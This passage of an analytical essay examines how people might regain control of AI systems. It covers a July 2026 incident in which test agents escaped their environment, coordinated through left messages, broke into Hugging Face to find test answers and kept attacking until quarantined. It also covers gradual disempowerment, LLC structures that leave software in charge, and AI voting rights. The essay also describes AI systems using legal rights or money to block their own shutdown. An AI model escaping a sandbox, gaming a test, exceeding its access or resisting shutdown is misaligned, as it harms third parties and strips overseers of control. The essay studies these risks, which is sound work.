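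The participants suggested some steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in every run they doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether anyone could switch off only those. Private companies, some of them abroad, had made and installed the machines, and a software switch might fail once an attacker controlled the software. For that reason, some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines.

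In two of the runs, some participants thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

An exercise like this cannot show how a real government would behave, and its designers chose a scenario that would expose gaps. After a week, they also told the participants who the attacker was, which a real government would have to work out for itself. The exercise therefore shows how doubt divides people's advice, but not how long the doubt would last, for which events in the summer of 2026 provided one real figure.

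### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on those models, most of them on an unreleased one, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. In an independent analysis, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack.

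The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later reporting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent at OpenAI leaves a message for other agents, and agents probe Hugging Face for weaknesses |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees some of the unusual activity, but its significance does not reach the leaders who handle the incident in July |
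| 5–8 July | OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the affected service; the agents are back on the internet by 8 July |
| 9 July | The agents break into an application on another company's cloud platform |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access; they turn to OpenAI's own networks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
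| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part |

Accounts give different starting dates for the attack because they count from different events. Fortune (2026) dates it from 9 July, while Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf gave 11 July in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) explains that the first recovered action was on 9 July and that the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems two days later.

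Counting from 11 July, Hugging Face shut the agents out in about two days, and OpenAI was the first to identify their source, after nine days. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could not tell which model had powered the agents or whether that model was openly available, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. People familiar with the investigation told Satter and colleagues that by the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had contained the threat and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said that Satter and colleagues' report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

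The agents did limited but real damage in those two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security tools. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

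After the agents were shut out of Hugging Face, they kept working for six more days, now against OpenAI, and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters on the day OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the model. Repairing the service that the agents had misused did not stop them either. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July and then restarted its tests, so the agents were soon looking for another way out. They stopped for good only when OpenAI ended the tests and quarantined the unreleased model's weights.

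The evidence for this last step comes mostly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore covers the attack but not the week in which OpenAI noticed and stopped it.

Other intrusions took much longer to come to light. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, did not find traces of the 13 May probing until September. OpenAI said it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI's report described. The researchers found no evidence that the probing had led to a breach. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them.

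On 18 June OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew of it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A victim that learns of an intrusion only from the company whose agents carried it out can't start responding until that company reports it.

### What the owners had in their favour

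Recovery worked in July because Hugging Face wanted the agents out, OpenAI wanted its model stopped, and both controlled the systems involved. Hugging Face controlled the servers the agents had entered, while OpenAI ran the tests and held the model's weights. Neither company needed a court order or a treaty, and they could settle matters between themselves as soon as they were in touch. A wider loss of control could remove each of these advantages.

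The owner might not want to stop the systems. OpenAI had little reason to continue a test that had turned into a break-in. A company would have more reason to wait for better evidence if its agents earned most of its income and their misbehaviour was harder to prove. If AI systems had legal rights, the owner might also need permission to stop them.

The hardware might not have a single owner. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of an unreleased model, but not weights it had already published. If copies were running on rented or stolen servers in several countries, each server's owner, like Hugging Face, could remove the agents from its own machines but not stop them elsewhere.

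There might be nobody outside the compromised systems to notice an attack. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion from systems that the agents did not yet fully control, and it says that it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. This worked because its AI tools were not helping the attackers. Defenders could not be sure of that if they all relied on the same model as the attackers. The agents were also looking for answers to a test, and a system whose aim was to keep running would have had more reason to hide.

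OpenAI has tried to shorten its own delay. Axios reports that its staff must now pause any activity that sets off an alarm unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like an expiring licence, this makes stopping the default. The rule is sensible for a laboratory, where a mistaken pause delays some research. The July incident did not affect OpenAI's products or their availability, so ending the tests did not interrupt service to customers. An operator of a payment network or a hospital system could not adopt the rule so easily, because pausing for a false alarm would itself do serious harm.

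## Dependence on AI and the will to take control back

OpenAI could end its tests in July 2026 without interrupting anyone else's work. Stopping AI systems that people rely on is disruptive, and may become more so for years before anyone considers doing it. People might then control every off switch but be unable to bear the consequences of using one, or most of them might not want to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, gives the fullest account of how a society could reach that state. In their scenario, people lose influence because companies, governments and audiences keep choosing AI over other people. This can happen even if no AI system tries to seize power and each does exactly what its operator asks.

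### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though not always justly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or shop. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. The paper suggests that people overlook this protection because "we have never seen its absence".

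AI could remove the need for people one role at a time. Once it does a job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't. Managers, officials and artists face similar pressure, and those who resist it tend to be replaced by those who give in.

People would then have less influence through voting and spending too. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Citizens could still elect a government, but AI systems might draft its laws, advise ministers on them and carry them out. If taxes on AI profits funded the government, a general strike would cost it little.

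Dependence on AI would also remove a constraint on culture. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is otherwise critical of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, agrees with its point that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A movement that persuaded everyone to stop working would soon run out of food, but it could continue if machines did the work.

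Losing human control in one domain would speed up its loss in others. Parliaments normally regulate companies, and newspapers expose wrongdoing in parliaments. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising for looser rules, which would let them replace more people.

This feedback is why Kulveit and colleagues call the result effectively irreversible. Nothing physical would stop people from taking control back, but they would need money, votes, strikes or public opinion, and all of these would have weakened together. AI would also give the state stronger ways to shape what people think, making it harder for opponents to organise. In the worst case, people could no longer obtain enough resources to feed themselves.

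The conclusion holds only if all these tools fail at about the same time. If elections still worked properly in one large country, its voters could start to repair the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that individually reasonable decisions can together weaken institutions, but they deny that dependence necessarily leads to disempowerment.

### Skills that fade

People who switch off an AI system have to do its work themselves or go without, and they may have forgotten how to do it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers looked only at examinations done without it, and compared the three months before its introduction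 with the three months after.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so the software may not explain the whole drop. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not test whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a few weeks of practice. If they would, the loss matters little for regaining control, because a hospital could switch off the software and accept somewhat worse results for a while. But doctors who had trained with the software from the start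 would have no earlier skill to recover.

Relying on AI does not always weaken people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, treats deference as harmful only under certain conditions, such as when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. A patient who follows sound advice and understands the reasons for it may lose nothing. But if every patient and doctor relied on the same system, few people would be left who could tell when its advice had got worse.

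### States that no longer need their citizens

Even people who kept their skills might lack the power to make anyone use those skills. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future state funded by AI to one funded by oil. A government that gets most of its money from oil needs little of its citizens' taxes or work, so it has less reason to pay for good schools or listen to complaints. This is part of what economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive on a larger scale, since it could replace workers in nearly every industry.

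Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its citizens have kept control of the money. Some Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which resembles the comfortable disenfranchisement described earlier. AI could leave people in a weaker position than oil does, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems did these jobs, a government would have less to fear from its own staff. Norway's case suggests that institutions have the best chance of surviving a new source of income if they already bind the government when it arrives.

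*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) applies a similar argument to bargaining between people and AI systems that do not care about them. In its model, the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI systems stop depending on them. Institutions can then protect people only while the following condition holds:

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > share of resources that people need

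Suppose, for illustration, that people need 10% of all resources. If AI systems would lose 4% by doing without people and another 3% in a conflict, the total of 7% is less than the 10% people need, so it is too small to protect them. If the AI systems would lose 8% in a conflict instead, the total would be 12%, which is enough. A working means of shutdown could therefore partly make up for people no longer being useful, because it would increase what the AI systems lose in a conflict.

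The paper argues that people would lose out to AI systems that didn't need them if those systems merely wanted the same resources, such as land and energy. This is its reply to the possibility that such systems might leave people alone. The conclusion doesn't apply to AI systems that care about people, and the paper leaves open how likely those systems are.

### Nobody wants to go first

Competition also makes it harder to regain control. Two rival firms, A and B, can each keep people in charge of important decisions or hand those decisions to AI. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each pair.

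| | B keeps people in charge | B hands over to AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| A keeps people in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A hands over to AI | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people in charge, A gets 4 by handing control to AI and 3 by keeping people in charge. If B hands over control, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by keeping people in charge. A does better by handing over control in either case, and so does B. They therefore end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both kept people in charge.

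The table also shows why the firms would struggle to return to human control. A firm that returns alone drops from 2 to 1. Both would gain by returning together, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat. The pressure to hand over control may begin before AI systems can run a firm by themselves. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, so a worker may have to choose between using the assistant and losing the job.

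A tax could change the result. If a government charged each firm more than 1 for handing control to AI, keeping people in charge would pay better whatever the rival did. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on income from AI, with the proceeds going to people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports trying this but asks how tax officials could tell AI income from human income once most people work under AI direction. The problem is worse between countries because there is no world government to collect the tax. Countries would need a treaty and a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

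### People who want to keep their AI systems

Even if people could take control back from AI systems, they might prefer things as they are. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o and compared its removal to losing a friend. They campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February.

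The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months. Most of its supporters probably wanted a product back and had no view on who should control AI, but people can obstruct a shutdown without having such a view. OpenAI could eventually ignore them because they were few and it had other models to offer. A government would find it much harder to ignore objections if it tried to withdraw a companion used by a tenth of its voters. The model's appeal also didn't prove that it was good. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users too much.

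Some people might even hand power to AI systems because they thought it was right. Companies could build systems that seem conscious and ask for freedom, perhaps because customers find a companion inauthentic if it has no wishes of its own, or because families want a convincing copy of a dead relative. People who believed these systems had feelings might give them pay, property and eventually the vote. The systems could copy themselves, so they might soon outnumber human voters.

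This could turn out badly for people even if the digital minds shared human values. A digital mind might need far fewer resources than a person to live well. If the difference were large enough, the minds might consider it wasteful to spend so much on people, much as a government might hesitate to spend a trillion dollars on one patient. But they might also feel grateful to the people who made them, or respect those people's legal property rights. No one knows which of these considerations would prevail.

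The public may never agree to give AI systems rights, since the danger of giving votes to beings that can copy themselves is easy to see. In a survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025), experts predicted that within a decade of the creation of digital minds, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them and about a third would support civil rights. These are guesses about reactions to something that doesn't yet exist. But even a third of the population could prevent the agreement needed to take control back, especially if they believed that doing so meant enslaving someone.

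### Whether people would judge well enough to object

People could also fail to act because their attention was elsewhere. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. AI systems that select news to attract attention make it worse. Governments then move analysts from prevention to emergencies, and the specialists who could forecast long-term risks leave. Human deliberation starts to look too slow, so officials delegate more decisions to AI and get less practice at making their own. Eventually they lack the expertise to challenge the systems' recommendations.

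Sahoo adds that the systems would preserve the values people held when they set the systems' goals. If people's moral views changed by 2050, they might no longer have institutions capable of changing the goals to match, even though elections and budgets would continue. In his simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, extend this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts based on observed governments. The more useful result is that a right to contest decisions does little good once nobody is competent to use it.

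In Sahoo's causal chain, people's judgement declines after they delegate, but the decline may have come first. The US National Center for Education Statistics reported in 2024 that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. AI chatbots had hardly begun to spread by then. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

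Literacy is only a rough guide to political judgement, and other researchers have disputed how Gilens and Page interpreted their data. But if the findings are broadly right, Kulveit and colleagues start by overestimating how well states serve people, and Sahoo's simulated societies start with more capacity than real ones have. People would then have less time to act than either account suggests, and restoring the institutions of 2020 would not be enough to give most people control.

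### What the critics say

Past automation seems to count against the premise that AI will remove the need for people. Machines have destroyed many kinds of jobs since the eighteenth century, yet people in industrial countries became richer and most of them gained the vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that technology has usually benefited people because thriving economies and states still needed them to take part, whereas their argument concerns AI that outcompetes people in almost every role. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on AI reaching that level. If people remain essential even in a few important jobs, they can still refuse to do them.

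Davidson challenges a different premise, that people could lose control even if AI systems did what their operators wanted. He thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario depend either on misaligned AI, which pursues aims its operators did not intend, or on a few people gathering power for themselves. If AI systems were truthful and obedient, a shareholder or president who noticed they were losing influence could ask the systems for advice or tell them to hand back control.

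In later discussions of the paper, its co-authors replied that most AI systems will serve institutions rather than individuals. A ministry's systems might protect the ministry's interests against the minister and the public. They also doubted that organisations could wait for humans to deliberate and still compete with rivals that let AI decide. Powerful people might even accept a bargain in which they stayed rich for a century and then their AI systems took over.

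Davidson's objection is strongest for the most powerful people. It is hard to see why a billionaire with a loyal and highly capable adviser would lose control by accident. But most people don't own a company or run a government. If 50 families could recall every AI system in a country and its parliament could not, those families would be in control, but the other citizens would have no way to regain it.

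Another objection is that votes and purchases will not lose their influence, because people will keep their votes and their property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers worries about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests taxing AI systems and directing the money mainly to people who lose their jobs to automation.

Kulveit has answered this objection with the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Officials still collect customs revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it, whereas medieval kings had a great deal. Ownership could also come to exist in name only if the state stopped enforcing it. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more money, but a pensioner may have nothing else to live on, and in an economy run by AI nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's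 position.

The royal example also supports the critics, because the English kings' loss of power was obvious at the time. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is poor evidence that people would give up real power without resisting.

The economist Tyler Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. He also expects competing AI systems to keep one another in check, because AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz answers that nobody needed to be in overall charge as long as power depended on human cooperation. He adds that the scenario does not require AI systems to collude, because competition between them pushes people out. The second point is persuasive, since rivalry between AI systems might prevent any one of them from taking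 over but would not make people necessary again.

### Keeping recovery affordable

People can prepare for recovery while they still have the skills and the money. In March 2019 a cyberattack disabled thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. According to the BBC, the company switched some production lines to manual operation, and retired workers came back to help run them. The plants could keep working because they had manual controls and the company could find people who knew how to use them, though the attack still cost it about £45 million.

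An organisation that relied on AI could keep a similar fallback. A bank could maintain a simple payment system that did not use AI and process some of its payments through it every month. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without software, to keep doctors in practice and show how much skill they had lost. An unassisted doctor may miss a growth that the software would have found, so some of this practice could use simulators and recorded examinations instead.

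Sahoo proposes similar protection for governments. Constitutions would guarantee budgets for long-term work, so that ministers could not divert the money in every crisis, and would reserve some important decisions for people, even if people took longer to make them. He accepts that this would be inefficient. Capital controls and limits on corporate political speech would help stop economic failures from spreading to politics.

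Competition would tempt organisations to drop all of these measures. A bank that paid for a second payment system would have higher costs than a rival that didn't, just as a firm that kept people in charge loses out in the table. Regulators would therefore have to require fallbacks from every bank and test them with little warning. The staff running the tests would have to include people who joined after the AI systems arrived, because retired employees who remember the old methods will not always be available.

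## What legal rights for AI systems would prevent

A country that maintained its fallbacks could switch off an AI system and cope with the interruption. It would still need legal authority to switch the system off, or officials willing to act without it. Authority is rarely a problem today, because the law treats an AI system as property and its owner can stop it for almost any reason. If the system had rights, the owner's decision might no longer be enough to stop it.

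### Thin and thick personhood

A *legal person* can hold rights and duties of its own, and it doesn't need a mind. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) uses a deliberately thin version of legal personhood, which covers only basic legal functions such as owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued. Thick personhood adds political rights, such as free speech and the vote.

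Many real legal persons fall between these two forms. A company in the United States can spend money to influence an election but cannot vote in it. Neither form automatically includes a right not to be destroyed, since courts dissolve companies. A legislature that wanted to protect AI systems from deletion would have to add that right separately.

### What each right would hinder

Property rights would remove the easiest way to stop an AI system, which is to stop paying for the computers it runs on. A system that owned money and servers could pay its own bills, so the government would have to confiscate its property to stop it. The right to own its weights would matter even more, because a developer who wanted to retrain a faulty system might need its consent or a court order.

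The right to make contracts would give other people a stake in keeping an AI system running. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) borrows Bayern's earlier example of software that runs a vending-machine business and pays people to install and stock the machines. If a government closed the business, those workers would lose income and its suppliers might not be paid what they were owed. Both groups would have reason to oppose the closure, even if they had never thought about rights for AI.

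Standing, the right to bring a case in court, matters most when an AI system's owner and the government agree on what to do with it. If the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face had had standing, its lawyer could have asked a judge to block OpenAI from quarantining the model's weights, even though both OpenAI and Hugging Face wanted it stopped.

*Due process* is the right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes something away. A hearing would delay the shutdown of an AI system, but the notice could do more damage by warning a system that meant to escape. American companies also have some protection against unreasonable searches. If that protection covered an AI system's memory, inspectors might need evidence of wrongdoing before they could search it, which would make it harder for people to notice that they had lost control.

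The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that society must be able to monitor even privately owned computers if these can run digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally. One of their reasons is that an owner could otherwise mistreat these minds unseen. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a computer, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else.

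A right not to be destroyed would obstruct a shutdown most directly, but the extent would depend on what counts as destruction. If the right covered every running copy, a company might break the law by ending a conversation, and it could not replace a faulty model with a repaired one. If the right covered only the model's weights, people could stop all the copies as long as they kept the file containing the weights.

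Bostrom and Shulman recommend something close to the second rule. They want developers to store enough information to reconstruct the most advanced systems later, preferably including the full state of each copy when it stops. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running cost on storage. They want people to be able to revive the systems one day and treat them better. Storing this information would also make a shutdown easier to defend in court, because it would no longer be final. But somebody would have to guard the files, since a thief could restart the copies.

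A right to free speech would affect people's decision about whether to shut AI systems down, but would not itself prevent a shutdown. According to *V Argentině chtějí robotické „ne-lidské“ společnosti*, a Czech opinion piece in Lidovky.cz, the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that a company run by AI would use its money to prevent its own deletion, for example by donating to election campaigns. Bostrom and Shulman accept that speech rights would need adapting for systems with superhuman abilities, and compare this to the limits that campaign finance laws place on billionaires.

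### One shutdown order, two legal positions

Suppose an AI system runs a freight company from servers in a data centre in the same country. It sets the routes, hires the drivers and answers the customers. Inspectors find that it has been falsifying safety records, and a ministry orders the data centre to shut the system down.

If the system is property, a ministry's order to shut it down concerns the company's owners. If they agree, the servers can be off by evening. They may instead go to court and ask a judge to suspend the order until trial. The judge would usually consider whether money could repair the harm if the order turned out to be wrong. The owners stand to lose income, which the ministry could repay, so the judge will probably let the shutdown go ahead and leave compensation for later.

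If the system were instead a legal person that directed the company without human owners and had a right not to be destroyed, its lawyer would ask the same judge for the same suspension. The test that favoured the ministry would then favour delay, because money could not repair the harm if the party entitled to it no longer existed. Customers with goods in transit may also ask to be heard. During the proceedings, the system would still have its income and could use it to rent servers in another country.

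Thin personhood alone would give the system a much weaker case. It could go to court and insist on proper procedure, but the judge could treat it like any other company that had broken the law and let the ministry seize its servers. Even if the system had the stronger right, the judge might order the data centre to stop the copies and preserve the weights. A legislature could make that compromise the rule in advance, which would remove much of the reason for delay.

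The ministry would also have more freedom in an emergency. In 1908 the US Supreme Court upheld Chicago's power to seize and destroy spoiled food without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. The case for acting without a hearing would be stronger for an AI system that was endangering lives than for spoiled food. It would be less clear for a system that had falsified safety records, and a careful official might wait for a judge rather than risk acting unlawfully.

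### Companies with nobody in charge

An AI system might acquire many of these rights without any legislature deciding to grant them. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American company law already makes this possible. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a type of company whose owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like in a private contract called the operating agreement. It has four steps:

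1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company then owns the software that directs it. The software is still legally property and has no rights, but it can use the company's rights to buy a house or hire a lawyer. Bayern considers only thin personhood and sets constitutional rights aside. LoPucki thinks constitutional rights would come with the company. In the United States, these would include rights to privacy, equal protection of the laws, free speech and spending on political campaigns.

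Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, objects to the last step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and Scherer expects courts to reject a company that has none. Bayern answers that the same statute provides for periods without members, and that Virginia allows a company to start without members and sets no default deadline for adding them. Under the model law many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.

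LoPucki is far more worried than Bayern about the consequences, and he also doubts parts of Bayern's reading of the law. But he accepts a variation in which the founder creates two companies, makes each the sole member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, as the law requires, but neither has a human member.

Even a company with human members could be set up so that they cannot control it. Bayern imagines one with 1,000 members, chosen almost at random and each paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and 20 have agreed in advance to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favour, so the software stays in charge. Four people who believed in the project could do the same more cheaply by promising one another not to interfere.

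These methods remove human control only from inside the company. Bayern points out that the state can still regulate the company, sue it or dissolve it, and legislatures can repeal the statutes that made it possible. But somebody would first have to find out that no human controls the company, and operating agreements are private. LoPucki cites an experiment in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies in 181 countries. Of the firms approached, 22% did not require any identity documents.

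### Why governments might not close the gap

Bayern thinks legislatures could easily amend their company laws, but LoPucki thinks competition between governments would stop them. A company can register almost anywhere, do business almost anywhere else, and remain subject to the company law of the place where it registered. Governments therefore compete for the fees that registrations bring in, mostly by asking less of companies. This is called *charter competition*. In 2005, registrations supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue.

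If Delaware banned companies without human controllers, founders could register in Nevada or the Seychelles instead. Existing companies could also leave, without moving an office or a server. They could merge into a new company elsewhere, convert into a foreign company where the laws of both places allow it, or sell all their assets to a foreign company and close. Delaware couldn't dissolve a company that had left. A single state that tightened its law would lose revenue and achieve little, so LoPucki expects few to try.

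The same motive appears in the debate over Delaware's proposal for companies that an AI agent would manage. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this" because so many businesses register there (*Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*). But the draft bill would require more of these companies than of ordinary ones, including a log of the agent's activities, which doesn't fit LoPucki's prediction that competition ends in no meaningful regulation.

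One of his more specific predictions has had a mixed result. He thought Congress was very unlikely to make companies disclose the people who ultimately own them, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect.

The greatest weakness in LoPucki's argument is that moving a company's registration does not move the servers that run its software. He accepts that a government can seize whatever assets a foreign company keeps on its territory, so American officials could reach servers in Ohio even if the company moved its registration to the Seychelles. The software could move as well, and LoPucki assumes, without arguing for it, that governments would fail to control software directly. If they succeeded, for example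 by licensing chips, it would matter much less where the company was registered. Charter competition would still make it harder to learn who or what controlled a company's money.

### Sheltering behind people's rights

An AI system with no rights and no company of its own could still benefit from the rights of people who wanted to keep it. Its owner can demand compensation if the government takes it, and can challenge a search of the premises. Its users have an interest in privacy, because an agent that manages someone's correspondence has that person's letters in its memory, and inspectors can't examine the agent without reading them.

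Users' right to hear what an AI system produces may also protect the system. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida issued an early ruling in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbots a 14-year-old boy had used before his suicide. She was not prepared to treat the chatbots' output as speech at that stage, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. By the same reasoning, people attached to an AI companion might challenge a law that silenced it.

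An owner's property rights protect an AI system from shutdown only while the owner chooses to assert them. An owner who loses confidence in a system can switch it off, whereas a system with legal standing could oppose its owner in court. The state can also buy out an owner who refuses to shut a system down. But if AI systems did most of a country's work, their market value might exceed anything the government could pay. The government would then need either the owners' agreement or a change in the law on compensation, and the owners would be among the richest people in the country.

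### Votes for minds that can be copied

The right to vote needs separate treatment because it could give AI systems power over all the other rights, including the power to keep them. A human takes about eighteen years to reach voting age, while an AI system can be copied as soon as a chip is free. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) conclude that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a large enough population of digital minds to political control, including over welfare payments and property rules. They are not hostile to digital minds, and they argue that people would also need new voting rules if they could duplicate themselves.

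Suppose that a country with 170 million human voters, roughly the number registered in the United States, gives the vote to the 8 million copies in the earlier hardware example. Suppose also that the number of copies doubles every six months. This growth rate is an assumption chosen for illustration. The copies equal the human voters after:

0.5 years × log₂(170 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.2 years

From then on, people could not take the vote back without the consent of some of the copies. If the number of copies doubled every two years instead, it would take 8.8 years to reach that point. Hardware would not necessarily prevent this. At 40 copies per chip, 170 million copies would need about 4.3 million chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total.

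The copies could block repeal well before they became a majority, because people would probably disagree about it. The table assumes that everyone votes and that all the copies vote together.

| What the copies could do | Copies needed | Time taken |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defeat a repeal that 60% of people support | 34 million | 1.0 years |
| Block a repeal that needs a two-thirds majority, even if all people support it | 85 million | 1.7 years |
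| Match all human voters | 170 million | 2.2 years |
| Reach a two-thirds majority without any human votes | 340 million | 2.7 years |

Copies that worked for rival firms might disagree about taxes or trade, but they would have a common interest in keeping the vote. People could also lose an election to copies that were still under human control, because a developer who trained them to share his politics would have 8 million reliable supporters and could make more.

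Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Their two papers describe several ways to do this, which would have very different results in the example.

The most effective measure would make a system share its vote with the copies it creates. The original 8 million votes would then remain 8 million, about 4.5% of the total, however many copies there were. Officials would have to know which system had produced which copy, and a developer might claim that a slightly altered copy was a new individual. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them.

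Another option is to limit reproduction, either with a quota or by requiring whoever creates a mind to deposit enough money for its needs. A quota that held growth to 1% a year would delay the crossing point for about 300 years. A deposit would do less, since a rich owner could pay it. Both measures depend on knowing what runs on every large computer, which is partly why Bostrom and Shulman want to monitor private hardware.

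In *Strange Intelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person who creates a million duplicates just in time to register for an election, and he considers a waiting period before new duplicates can vote. This would stop them from voting in that election. But if the number of copies kept growing at the assumed rate, the waiting period would delay the crossing point only by its own length, so a four-year wait would move it from 2.2 years to 6.2.

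Shulman and Bostrom also propose ensuring that a large majority of digital minds want to uphold protections for people and would build the same wish into their successors. This might help prevent a loss of control, but it's of little use for regaining it. If developers could reliably give AI systems such values and trust them to pass the values on, people would have much less reason to fear losing control.

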